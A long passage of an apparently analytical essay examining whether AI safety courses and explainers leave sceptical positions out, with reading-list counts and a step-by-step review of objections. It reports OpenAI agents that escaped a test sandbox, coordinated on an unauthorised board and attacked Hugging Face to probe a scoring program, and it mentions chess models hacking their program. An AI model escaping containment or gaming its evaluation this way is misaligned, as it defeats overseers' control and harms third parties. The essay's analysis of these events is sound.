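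Others disputed Garfinkel's account of the history. One commenter pointed out that he had published objections himself, and Garfinkel agreed that good critiques dated back more than ten years, naming Robin Hanson and Katja Grace. Another researcher did not remember any consensus on sudden, imminent AGI and thought that the main disagreements of 2020 were already visible in 2016. But this researcher did remember the deference, with people spending long conversations interpreting a cryptic remark they had heard third-hand when they could have been taking a course in machine learning. A third person remembered the period more as Garfinkel did.

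A lack of critics was not the main problem if good criticisms were in print and newcomers still heard that the case was overwhelming. One participant in the discussion suggested an official, regularly updated source giving the best arguments for and against the movement's main beliefs.

A weakness of Garfinkel's own critique was that he had made much of it in conversation and slides. *A long reply to Ben Garfinkel on scrutinizing classic AI* introduces 80 minutes of video answering him and complains that an interview is a poor format for close criticism. Carlsmith's 2021 report later provided a written argument with numbered premises. Garfinkel reviewed it, and Hear This Idea's *Ben Garfinkel on AI Governance* lists the review among its readings.

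Sceptics have written even less that others can examine closely. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) found hardly any scholarly publications that argued rigorously against existential risk, so it reconstructed three arguments from the popular media. Thorstad has since added to the scholarly literature. An organiser in 2020 looking for a sceptical text as careful as the best ones on the other side would have had few to choose from.

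### Seventeen experts on the movement's mistakes

Between March 2023 and February 2024, Euan McLean of the research organisation FAR.AI asked 17 AI safety experts whether the movement had made any big mistakes. *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) groups their answers into themes.

| Mistake | Interviewees who raised it |
|---|---|
| Relying too heavily on abstract, theoretical arguments | 9 |
| Being too insular | 8 |
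| Communicating badly with the wider world | 6 |
| Helping to bring OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind into existence | 5 |
| Deferring to a few leading thinkers | 4 |
| Being too close to the big AI companies | 3 |
| Campaigning for a pause in AI development | 3 (1 other supported a pause) |
| Neglecting the public and government policy | 3 |

A count of nine means that nine interviewees raised the point; the other eight did not necessarily disagree. Everyone McLean approached took existential risk at least somewhat seriously. Several interviewees criticised Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, but nobody from it was available.

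Deference and reliance on theory are the themes closest to one-sided teaching, which is not a theme itself. The nine interviewees who criticised reliance on theory mostly meant the arguments of Bostrom and Yudkowsky. The researcher Alex Turner said that people who liked these arguments underestimated how much a long chain of reasoning can weaken with each step. He also accused Bostrom of the mistake about reward that organisers sometimes pass on to newcomers. Six interviewees criticised the messaging. Four thought some voices were too extreme or weird, while David Krueger thought the field was too afraid to say plainly that AI might take over.

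Two of the critics, Jamie Bernardi and Ngo, had built the best-known introductory course. Bernardi, a founder of BlueDot Impact, told McLean that AI was not developing as the early theorists had pictured, and that a system that did seek power might have learned to do so from humans rather than through instrumental convergence. He was also uneasy that a movement with so much influence on policy relied on the judgement of so few people. Ngo thought the movement was too inclined to gather money and influence, and gave recruiting high-school students as an example. He said that outsiders could not easily tell its stated motives from a wish for power.

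McLean concluded that the field was more divided than outsiders might think. Seven interviewees accepted the story of a takeover by misaligned AI to some degree, and two rejected it outright. A newcomer who hears only that story therefore misses disagreements within the field as well as the views of outside sceptics.

### The case for a shorter pitch

One response to complaints about long chains of argument is to shorten the argument. Neel Nanda (2022), who had just joined Anthropic, proposed in *Post 45* cutting introductions to effective altruism down to "Holy shit, x-risk". He argued that two claims justified most of what the movement wanted people to do: AI has at least a 1 per cent chance of causing human extinction in his lifetime, and engineered or natural pandemics have at least a 0.1 per cent chance.

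Nanda wanted introductions to AI risk to drop the moral philosophy, especially longtermism, the view that what matters most is the effect of our actions on the far future. Many introductions began with it. Nanda doubted it but still worked on AI safety. He argued that each extra premise was another chance to lose the listener. One person who had just finished an eight-week introductory programme agreed. They had got stuck on the philosophy and begun to wonder whether to identify with effective altruism at all.

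The short pitch is in one respect less one-sided than what it would replace, because newcomers no longer have to accept a contested moral theory. It also sets a low bar. A reader who gave each of Carlsmith's six premises a 50 per cent chance would put the chance of catastrophe at about 1.6 per cent. That is above Nanda's threshold for AI, though Carlsmith's conclusion includes catastrophes short of extinction. Nanda's own estimate was 10 to 20 per cent. He called these "really weird beliefs" and said newcomers were right to be sceptical at first.

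Readers raised several objections:

- A serious problem is not enough. People also need a plan that makes it smaller, and many in the field think that some safety research does nothing or makes things worse.
- Without the far future, the case for working on extinction is less clear. One reader supposed that $100 billion would cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points and counted seven generations of eight billion people. That came to about $1,800 per life saved, not hugely better than the $4,500 or so that a good malaria charity needs. Others replied that the first $10 billion would achieve at least as much.
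- A speaker who says "even if there's a 1 per cent chance" may have no evidence that the chance isn't 0.001 per cent. But the reader who pressed this point thought it reasonable to act if one was confident that the chance was at least 1 per cent.
- Effective altruists are supposed to be asking how to do the most good, and a pitch that begins with the answer may attract people who are less interested in the question. The reader who said this later withdrew it, persuaded that someone could make the pitch in a rational and truth-seeking way.

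Nanda had already raised a version of the last objection, saying that a movement built on his pitch might fail to notice the next important problem, or have "poor epistemic health" in other ways. He accepted that risk, partly because he expected people to learn habits of careful thinking later. But many people never take a second course, so the pitch is their whole introduction, and it leaves out most of the reasons someone might put the chance of extinction far below 1 per cent.

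Another reader suggested opening with a survey in which AI researchers gave a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome. Quoting that figure without the spread of answers would repeat one of the mistakes the 2023 critic warned about.

### What has changed since

Introductions have become less theoretical. The 2025 explainer from 80,000 Hours draws more on experiments than its predecessor did. It also reports how widely Carlsmith's reviewers disagreed, as the 2023 critic wanted organisers to do for survey respondents. Carlsmith's reviewers and Thorstad have also given the classic arguments more scrutiny.

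Deference is harder to check because people often defer without realising it, as one of McLean's interviewees observed. Some people in the field are still asking for formal safeguards. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a code of eight principles, including openness, deliberate attempts to disprove one's own claims, and regular audits of uncertainty. It cites a 2021 essay by Alex Flint as an example of work that lacks such norms. The essay argues from four premises that AI risk should be taken seriously, but does not say how researchers should justify or check their claims. However, the code is for researchers, so a course organiser could ignore it.

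The complaint that the field neglects the public has had the most visible effect. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, published in spring 2026, describes how Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares treated public persuasion as a distraction for years before turning to a book tour, a protest and a meeting with Senator Bernie Sanders. The article also cites McLean's interviews and argues that the movement remains insular. The commentator Anton Leicht told Transformer that he was wary of explaining extinction to the widest possible audience without being confident that people knew enough to contribute. He had no solution to the knowledge gap between insiders and everyone else.

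More outreach does not make the message more balanced. John Sherman, who runs a non-profit that warns the public about extinction, told Transformer that his main concern was existential risk but that campaigners had to "take side roads to get to the destination", by raising worries about children, jobs and data centres. Sherman's plan resembles the bait-and-switch that Weiss-Blatt alleged, although he describes it openly.

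## Do the courses leave sceptical positions out?

Weiss-Blatt criticises films, surveys and donors but not reading lists, and the field's own critics mostly describe how organisers behave. Neither shows whether courses leave sceptics out. Finding out means checking the required reading, which several courses publish at least in part. In lists from 2025 and 2026, participants learn that experts disagree about how soon powerful AI will arrive, but almost none of the required reading is by anyone who rejects the argument for catastrophe.

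### A rule for counting

A supporter and a critic could go through the same list and come back with different numbers of sceptical texts, so a count needs a rule. Here, every required reading goes under one of four headings, according to its author's main point:

- Case for the risk: the author argues that AI could cause a catastrophe, or argues for one of the six steps of the standard argument.
- Background: the text is technical, describes the state of AI, or proposes what companies and governments should do.
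- Reported objections: someone who takes the risk seriously sets out other people's reasons for doubting it.
- Sceptic's own text: someone who rejects or strongly doubts a step argues against it.

Exercises do not count. Optional readings do not count either, because busy participants can skip them. A short open letter counts as much as a long essay.

Background texts are not always neutral. People who propose a treaty against dangerous AI usually assume the danger is real, but this is more a matter of overconfidence than of omission. Some readings could be classed as either "Case for the risk" or "Background", but reclassifying them would not affect the charge of omission, which depends on how many objections participants read and who wrote them.

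### One unit, reading by reading

The second unit of BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy* course, on what drives AI progress, shows how the rule works. In early 2026, it had nine required readings in three parts, with about two and a half hours to read them.

The part on technical trends had three readings: *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy*, *Scaling: The State of Play in AI* and *Trends in AI: Training Costs and Diffusion Speed*. The "triad" is algorithms, data and computing power. All three readings count as Background because a sceptic could read them without objecting to much.

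The next part covered the intelligence explosion, the idea that AI systems will do AI research and so greatly speed up progress. BlueDot Impact assigned *The Most Important Time in History Is Now*, Tim Urban's long 2015 essay *The AI Revolution: The Road to Superintelligence*, and *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short*, by Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board. All three argue that far more capable AI is coming, probably soon. This supports step 1, so they count as Case for the risk. Toner's is the least clear-cut, because she argues that even people who think of such AI as distant now tend to expect it within a couple of decades.

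The last part covered whether progress will accelerate further. *Unresolved debates about the future of AI*, also by Toner, and *Why do people disagree about when powerful AI will arrive?* are Reported objections, meaning that participants learn what the doubters think from someone else's account.

The ninth reading, *Common Ground between AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology*, is the hardest to classify. *AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI systems overtake humans within a few years. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread slowly, as electricity did, and that people can stay in control of it. People from both sides then wrote *Common Ground* together. It goes under Sceptic's own text because two sceptics helped to write it, but that is generous, since a joint article about points of agreement leaves little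 room to argue against the other side. By April 2026 BlueDot Impact was listing it as optional in the part on the intelligence explosion. If it had been moved there, the unit had no required text by a sceptic.

The unit has three readings that make the case for the risk, three that give background, two that report objections and at most one written by a sceptic. BlueDot Impact was not hiding the disagreement among experts, since a third of the required readings cover it.

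### Counts for five introductions

The rest of *AGI Strategy* is less balanced. The readings on steering the race to AGI in the opening unit, BlueDot Impact's *Unit 1*, are about companies and rival countries. One is Toner's *In search of a dynamist vision for safe superhuman AI*, in which she worries that some safety proposals would concentrate control over AI. Toner accepts that there is a problem and criticises the remedies, so this reading is Background. *Unit 3* begins with five required readings on threats, and *Unit 4* covers defences, such as a treaty and ways to prevent model theft.

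The count also includes readings from three of the six units in BlueDot Impact's technical course, those on why building safe AI is hard, safety techniques and defences.

Lens Academy's six-week introduction instead has one main text, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, supplemented by extra resources, according to *Reflections on Lens Academy*, a participant's account. The *AI Safety, Ethics and Society* course mainly follows its own textbook, so its row in the table counts chapters.

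| Course | Date of list | What the count covers | Case for the risk | Background | Reported objections | Sceptic's own text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Impact, *AGI Strategy* | January to April 2026 | 22 readings | 6 | 13 | 2 | 1 |
| BlueDot Impact, *Technical AI Safety* | Undated | 12 readings | 5 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| *AI Safety, Ethics and Society* | 2025 | 8 chapters | 1 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
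| Lens Academy, introduction | Undated | 1 book | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MAIA, *AI Safety Fundamentals* | Summer 2026 | Topics only | – | – | – | – |

The rows cannot be meaningfully added together, because a chapter, a book and a blog post are different units. For *AGI Strategy*, the count covers seven parts of the first four units and leaves out five other parts, including "Imagining a better future" and "Prioritising threat pathways". A sceptical essay in any of those five would change the row. The count also leaves out the four threats in the third unit, because each participant chose among them. BlueDot Impact required a total of five readings for two of these threats, power concentration and gradual disempowerment, and all five argue that there is a danger.

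MAIA publishes weekly topics but no readings, so outsiders cannot count them. The topics for summer 2026 include forecasts of AGI, several kinds of misalignment, instrumental convergence, AI control and export controls on China. None is labelled "objections" or "criticism", and the spring 2026 topics were nearly the same. A facilitator could still raise Thorstad's objection in the week on instrumental convergence. Since MAIA sets no work outside the meetings, what participants hear about sceptics depends heavily on the facilitator.

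A book written by one team can score under "Sceptic's own text" only if the team invites a sceptic to contribute, so the zeros for the textbook and Lens Academy are partly a result of the format. *AI Safety, Ethics and Society* could still have included a chapter on objections. None of its eight chapters is devoted to them, although an objection may well come up inside a chapter. The book does cover more than extinction, with sections on fairness, law and the distribution of AI's benefits, which are closer to the concerns of the present-harms critics.

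Participants in that course can also raise the objections themselves. One of its *Featured Projects* from summer 2025, David Rischel's *Do AI systems reason? On the significance of the 'stochastic parrot' debate*, received an honourable mention. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues coined the phrase "stochastic parrot" for a language model that strings words together without understanding them. But a participant who had never heard of the debate would not have chosen the topic.

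Lens Academy's choice is the most one-sided in the table. Its founder's reason was that the book, though not perfect, made "a relatively compelling case for AI takeover risk" for beginners. The participant had expected a wide range of sources but came to prefer the single book, because each discussion built on the one before. A beginner who follows one argument from start to finish may well understand it better than one who skims twelve articles. But this argument is towards the extreme end even of the field, since fewer than half of the experts McLean interviewed accepted the takeover story even in part. The founder plans to broaden the course, and mentions adding AI safety organisations and possible next steps for participants, but no opposing book.

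### Disagreement about when, and about whether

BlueDot Impact listed three more sceptical readings as optional at the end of Unit 2: Ege Erdil's *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* by the AI researcher François Chollet, and *GPT-5: The Case of the Missing Agent*. Making all three compulsory would have improved the unit but added little opposition to the six steps.

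Erdil thinks that powerful AI is decades away. Carlsmith's step 1 only requires such systems to be possible by 2070, so someone who expects them in 2055 agrees with him on that step. Chollet argues against the idea of a runaway process in which a system keeps making itself smarter. His argument undermines the sudden jump that Garfinkel found in the classic arguments, but Carlsmith's six steps do not depend on one. The third title is about the shortcomings of a model from 2025, and objections of that kind go out of date quickly.

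The unit on projected AI progress also follows this pattern. Two of its four required readings are chapters of *Situational Awareness*, in which the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts that superintelligence will arrive soon. *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* is optional reading.

Informed people most doubt steps 3 to 5, the claims that alignment is very hard, that systems will seek power, and that they will succeed. The readings heavily favour these claims. *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* by Holden Karnofsky, one of the five required readings on threats, argues for the claim in its title. None of the other four gives Thorstad's reply that a system can find power useful without going to extremes to get it. *AI Is Reviving Fears Around Bioterrorism. What's the Real Risk?* has the most sceptical title, but it is about people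 misusing AI.

A participant could therefore finish these readings knowing that experts disagree about whether AGI will come in 2030 or 2050, without learning that some of them think it would not try to take over at all. This is the strongest criticism about omitted views that the reading lists support. It is narrower than the claim that courses ignore sceptics, and adding one reading would easily fix the omission.

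BlueDot Impact may see the disagreement differently, as mostly about when to restrict AI rather than whether to. Its *course portfolio vision* predicts that people will "disagree fiercely about where to set the threshold" at which AI becomes dangerous enough to restrict, but that most would agree that nobody should train massively superhuman AI without guardrails.

Optimism about AI's benefits does not make someone a sceptic about its risks either. A unit called The Promise of AI requires *Machines of Loving Grace*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and *Moore's Law for Everything*, by OpenAI's, Sam Altman. Both essays describe great benefits, but Amodei and Altman also signed the 2023 statement on extinction. *The costs of caution*, also required, gives a reason not to delay AI, which is that people will die of diseases it might have cured. Someone can accept that and still accept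 all six steps. An organiser who wants to include the other side needs a reading that says the danger is small.

By late September 2026, BlueDot Impact had reorganised *AGI Strategy*. The first unit has a part on the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The third unit covers loss of control, authoritarianism and biological misuse, followed by a part called "Bring the arguments together". The fourth unit has a part called "Examining the objections", just before participants write their own assessment of the situation.

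This is a real change, because the spring outline had no such heading. How far the new section answers the charge depends on which objections it contains and who makes them. It directly follows "Pacing and alternative strategies" in the strategy unit, so the objections may be to slowing AI down rather than to the claim that AI is dangerous. If they include a sceptic's own case against step 4, much of the criticism above will be out of date.

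### What changed after 2023

The spring 2026 version already gave disagreement more room than its predecessor did. Reynolds (2023), in *AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)*, recorded the readings of the alignment course that BlueDot Impact had taken over from Cambridge. He had been a participant in 2021, and BlueDot Impact later offered him paid work as a facilitator. Across seven weeks, including the default week on governance, the course had about 50 required readings, counting those for people with more machine learning experience. None argued mainly against a step in the case for risk.

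The first week was about AGI. BlueDot Impact's *Unit 1* had nine required readings and 13 optional ones, and none of the 22 titles suggests a sceptical position. One required reading was by Nate Soares of MIRI, who later co-wrote the book that Lens Academy uses, and another was by Ngo himself. Week 2 included the chapter on instrumental convergence from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Carlsmith's report, which Ngo had added in 2021, was no longer on the list.

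The readings also came from a small group of authors. Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI, wrote or co-wrote seven of the 50 or so readings, partly because the course was technical and he had invented or helped to develop several of the methods it taught. Still, much of the list came from a few people who largely shared one another's worries.

At least one facilitator, Reynolds, included sceptics in his own notes. He wrote that Kai-Fu Lee, an AI investor and author, and other leaders in the field seemed to doubt that transformative AI would arrive this century. He then recommended an essay by Karnofsky as the best reply. His topics for the governance week also included *Why AI Will Save the World*, an optimistic essay by the investor Marc Andreessen that was not among the official readings.

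### What happens in the discussion

A reading list does not show what people say in the meetings. BlueDot Impact's *Template Session Plan* (2024), written for facilitators of a later version of the alignment course, includes 35 minutes on common arguments about AI safety. Participants spend five minutes voting on six statements by gut feeling, ten minutes discussing in pairs why they voted differently, and 15 minutes discussing the results as a group. Each participant then writes down one thing they learned, such as a belief they changed.

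Two of the statements are well-known objections: that people won't hand over control to systems they don't understand, and that good AIs will protect us from bad ones. Another, which participants could reject, is that transformative AI will be developed within 15 years. Someone who looked only at the required readings would miss these statements.

Lens Academy also asks participants for their doubts about the readings. After each one, participants wrote down what they remembered and then answered questions such as which claims they doubted and which assumptions they had noticed. Group members sometimes kept disagreeing for several days on Discord, a chat service.

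These exercises let doubters speak, but participants do not learn from them what the best-informed doubters think. A beginner who suspects that people could switch off a dangerous system will probably argue the point less well than an expert would, and her facilitator has probably heard it before. The Finnish data scientist also had a facilitator and weekly discussions, and she spent the discussions hiding her confusion. How often a group hears a strong objection is unknown, and it may vary more between facilitators than between courses.

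A count that leaves out the optional readings also makes the course look more one-sided than it is. Interested participants may read the optional pieces by Chollet and Erdil, and those who already have doubts are more likely to. But the participants who most need an opposing view may be those who have agreed with everything so far and see no reason to read further.

### Objections in two explainers

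An explainer has no facilitator, so its author has to supply the objections. The 80,000 Hours article on power-seeking AI lists ten. All of them are Reported objections under the rule above, because 80,000 Hours mostly words them itself and answers every one.

One would expect an article that argues for a conclusion to reply to every objection, and if 80,000 Hours believes it has a good answer, withholding it would not be more honest. But the author chooses how to word the objection as well as the reply, and a sceptic who might have put it differently has no chance to respond. Readers who want to check the author's version need to know where sceptics make their own case.

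Another 80,000 Hours introduction, *11 essential readings on AI safety, risk, and alignment* (2025), includes a little dissent, though again about timing. It lists Erdil's essay alongside *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness*, with a note that 80,000 Hours does not agree with everything on the list.

AISafety.info is an FAQ, so objections appear as questions and the site's own contributors write the answers. The contributors therefore always have the last word, however fairly they put the question. Readers also choose which answers to open, so someone who reads five out of several hundred may never come across an objection. But someone with a particular doubt can go straight to it, whereas in a long article she would have to read for half an hour first.

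Neither explainer therefore simply leaves the objections out. Critics who say that newcomers never meet a sceptic in person have a better case.

### Must a technical course reargue its premise?

A good defence of BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* course is that people who come to learn methods don't need to hear the whole argument for risk again. The course covers ways to train models, test them for dangerous abilities, find out what goes on inside them and limit what they can do. A sceptic could use most of these methods too, since companies want their models to follow instructions whether or not disobedient ones would take over the world. The course is for researchers, engineers and people early in their careers. On the course page, BlueDot Impact tells the last group that they already know AI safety matters.

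The reply works for lessons on methods and for the *Technical AI Safety Project Sprint*, in which participants carry out a project with a mentor. It also works for much of BlueDot Impact's course on biosecurity, because pandemics are dangerous whatever one thinks of the six steps. It is weaker for the governance course, because whether a government should require licences for large models depends a good deal on how likely a catastrophe is.

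Even in the technical course, the reply covers only part of the reading. Five of the 12 required readings in the table argue that AI is dangerous. One is *Why alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*, by the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, which supports step 3. The other four are about coups, gradual disempowerment, pandemics and the collapse of infrastructure. A technical course with room for these readings also has room for a sceptical one. People who will choose research projects have particular reason to read one, because the best project depends on which steps are true.

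The reply also assumes that participants have heard the objections elsewhere. BlueDot Impact strongly recommends taking *AGI Strategy* first, for "essential context", but does not require it. Most of the responsibility for teaching the objections therefore falls on that course.

BlueDot Impact could reply that people arrive at *AGI Strategy* already convinced too. Its page addresses readers who have "read some essays, watched the talks" and doubt that AI companies have a serious plan. But the page also invites newcomers, and if the general course relies on people's earlier reading to cover the objections, no course in the sequence has to teach them. The May 2026 outline of *Future of AI*, BlueDot Impact's short course for complete beginners, has no heading for objections. It goes from what AI can do to the benefits and risks of AGI, and then to what the reader can do about them. The reply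 is weakest for this course and for the introductions from MAIA, Lens Academy and *AI Safety, Ethics and Society*, because many of the people who take them have taken no earlier course.

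## Are contested premises presented as settled?

Authors who don't recommend any sceptical writers can still tell readers which steps of the argument people doubt. How confident they can be about each step depends on the evidence, which has changed a good deal since 2024. Events since then have made several objections to steps 1 and 2 out of date, but people still dispute steps 4 and 5.

### Steps 1 and 2: building the systems

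Step 1 is the claim that people will be able to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at work that brings power. The strongest objection is that today's methods cannot produce such systems, however much money companies spend. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, still calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, the French magazine Alliancy reported in September 2026. In the survey behind *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, conducted a couple of years earlier, only 27 per cent of researchers agreed that existing machine learning methods could produce AGI, and 42 per cent thought AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about.

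A weaker version of the objection, that machine learning produces only narrow tools, is out of date. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), companies now use AI agents to compare insurance plans, negotiate with suppliers and make sales calls, though the agents still make mistakes. Researchers also use AI to solve mathematical problems that had been open for decades. LeCun's version is harder to test because it is about systems that nobody has built yet.

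Forecasts have moved towards step 1. AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed machine learning researchers since 2016, asks when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Respondents saw an even chance of this by 2061 in the first survey and by 2042 in the December 2024 survey, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian financial newspaper Portfolio. But when AI Impacts asked when machines could take over every occupation, the answer was 2098. The two questions sound almost alike, and the researchers who ran the survey do not know why the answers differ by 56 years.

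*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports forecasts that the Forecasting Research Institute, which tracks forecasters' accuracy, collected from its panel in spring 2026. The median expert saw an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. The definition is demanding, since AGI must beat all but the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The experts' figures imply roughly a 40 per cent chance by 2050, and somewhere between 40 and 80 per cent by Carlsmith's date of 2070. The institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. An introduction can fairly call step 1 likely, but these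 forecasts don't justify saying it "will" happen.

Step 2, that companies and governments will have strong reasons to build such systems, is closer to settled. The best objection was that nobody profits from a machine they cannot control, so companies would sell tools that answer questions and leave the decisions to people. Steven Pinker's advice about a doomsday computer was "don't build one". Companies have since competed to sell agents that act for their users. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower development and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed, according to *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, on the Czech technology site SMARTmania. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, replied that the companies exaggerate how far they need to coordinate, and that each could stop on its own. He may be right,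 but the two chief executives would have had little need to ask for a slowdown if the incentives to keep going were weak.

### Is AI research speeding itself up?

A sceptic can accept both steps and still expect progress to be slow enough for people to correct their mistakes. There is less reason to expect this if AI systems have begun to accelerate AI research.

The evidence that AI systems help to build AI comes mostly from the companies developing them. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic said that its model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company adopted in May. In September it said that Claude had "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude had led.

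Thorstad doubts that this kind of growth can sustain itself. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who reviewed the academic literature on existential risk from AI, summarise his reasons: hardware is improving more slowly, each new idea takes more research than the last, and any route to better AI eventually runs into limits on resources. Others have looked for the acceleration and not found it. Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), gave agents the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. The writer Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), interprets OpenAI's scores on real research tasks as flat.

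Anthropic's figures cover only who writes the code, which is one part of research. A laboratory could automate all of its programming and still wait weeks for chips, experimental results and decisions about what to try next. The evidence on the other side includes only two case studies, and newer models may do better. An introduction can say that AI systems now do a large and growing share of the work of building AI, but the claim that this makes progress ever faster is still a prediction.

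### Steps 3 and 4: what the Hugging Face break-in showed

Step 3 is the claim that developers will find it much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build attractive systems that do. LeCun and others object that engineers design AI systems, whereas evolution shaped animals to survive and dominate. On this view, a machine has no such drives unless somebody builds them in, and engineers will gradually correct its faults, as they have with other technologies.

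In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking ability in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The agents got out and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI later invited METR, which measures the abilities of AI systems, and Redwood Research to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought their main purpose was to find out how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

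Nobody designed these agents to break into another company. They did it to better understand their score, which makes the case similar to that of the chess models that hacked their program, but on a much larger scale. The claim that AI systems misbehave in this way only in invented scenarios is now out of date. The case also weakens the argument that a system without a built-in drive for power will not pursue anything its developers did not offer it.

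But OpenAI's failure to contain one set of agents does not establish step 3, which compares how hard two things are. A sceptic can reply that OpenAI will learn from the failure. The agents were also taking a hacking test, so breaking in was close to what OpenAI had asked them to do. The Los Angeles Times wrote that the agents "hacked into a rival company to solve a problem", but that sentence doesn't mention that the problem was part of a hacking test.

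Step 4 is the claim that some systems will seek power over humans on a very large scale. Thorstad's objection, that a system can find power useful without going to extremes to get it, is still the strongest. The agents at Hugging Face took access that helped them with their task, as the milder forms of instrumental convergence predict. Nothing METR reported suggests that they would have gone on to disempower anyone, and the damage was far below Carlsmith's trillion dollars. Three years earlier, *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) had called the evidence on extreme forms of misaligned power-seeking "concerning but inconclusive". That still seems right, although the evidence for milder forms is now much stronger.

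An author can therefore state as fact that AI agents sometimes take access nobody gave them. The claim that AI systems will try to take power from humanity needs "might" instead of "will", and a mention of Thorstad or someone who agrees with him.

### Steps 5 and 6: could people still stop it?

Step 5 is the claim that AI systems' power over people would grow until nearly all of humanity was permanently disempowered. The most common objection, which *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* calls the "checkpoints" argument, is that people would have many chances to prevent this. According to this argument, people can decide not to build a superintelligent system. If they do build one, they can switch it off, it will need somebody to give it access to weapons, and it will depend on people for electricity and chips until the whole economy is automated.

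The philosophers who reconstructed the argument, one of whom works at the Future of Life Institute (FLI), don't find it convincing. They reply that a superintelligent system could earn money on financial markets, persuade people to help it, break into military networks and copy itself to other computers before anyone tried to switch it off. They think the first checkpoint is more promising, but people might not recognise a dangerous system before building it, and rival companies might not agree to stop. No leading AI company joined the pause that FLI called for in 2023.

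Most of this reply depends on how the philosophers define superintelligence. A system that greatly exceeds humans at planning and persuasion will by definition be good at getting around them. Carlsmith's argument also covers less capable systems, which might find getting around humans much harder. The reply about the first checkpoint doesn't have this weakness, because it depends on how people and companies behave.

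Both sides can cite the break-in at Hugging Face as evidence. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the attack ran from 11 to 13 July, Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. The people running the test had not known what was happening, so the simplest version of the objection, that someone would notice straight away and shut the system down, no longer looks safe. But people did notice within days, and OpenAI then moved to contain the agents. The two sides disagree about whether people could do the same with a far more capable system, and no incident so far has tested this.

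Some scientists doubt the physical part of the scenario. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Eric Xing, who has doctorates in both microbiology and computer science, compares making a deadly virus to building with Lego without instructions. The sequence, temperature and order must all be right, and one misplaced piece makes the whole thing collapse. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project answers that people already ask AI systems which laboratory experiments to run, so a cleverer system could trick one of those people into making the virus. Nate Soares suggests it could use an automated laboratory. Xing's point is good evidence against a quick and easy plague, but a system would not have to kill everyone to satisfy step 5.

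Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, makes the more general complaint to Scripps News that scientists should make claims others can prove or disprove. This is a reasonable objection to step 5, since only the catastrophe itself would confirm it. But the claim that people will always keep control is no easier to test, because controlling one system doesn't show that people will control the next.

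The same philosophers examine two other popular arguments. Neither of them denies a step:

- The philosophers find little evidence for the distraction argument, which the present-harms critics make, and point out that California's governor signed bills on deepfakes in the same month that he vetoed one on catastrophic risk.
- The argument from human frailty says that AI is dangerous only because people are careless, ignorant or malicious, so ordinary precautions against those faults will do. The philosophers reply that people may need to study the worst scenarios to learn which faults matter.

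Few sceptics attack step 6, that the permanent loss of human power would be an existential catastrophe. The most interesting objection is that AI systems might be worthy successors. Bareis and colleagues discuss a paper in which two philosophers propose that humanity consider making robot "heirs" to pass on the best of itself. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, 57 per cent of respondents agreed that some AI systems, now or later, might have a welfare that people should care about, but someone can hold that view and still think it would be terrible if such systems took over.

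### What the experts disagree about

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) examined where optimists and pessimists about AI disagree. They used three language models to extract the arguments about AI that guests made on Lex Fridman's interview podcast from 2018 to March 2026. These arguments yielded 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk. They paired each optimistic conclusion with each pessimistic one, except when both came from the same speaker. In 7,526 of the 9,182 pairs, the two conclusions could not both be true.

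For nearly all of those pairs, the models then identified the conflicting premises and sorted them by type. A disagreement is a "root" if it would remain even if the speakers resolved all the others.

| Kind of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| What will happen | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| What is true now | 38.6% | 19.0% |
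| What is good or bad | 16.6% | 11.1% |

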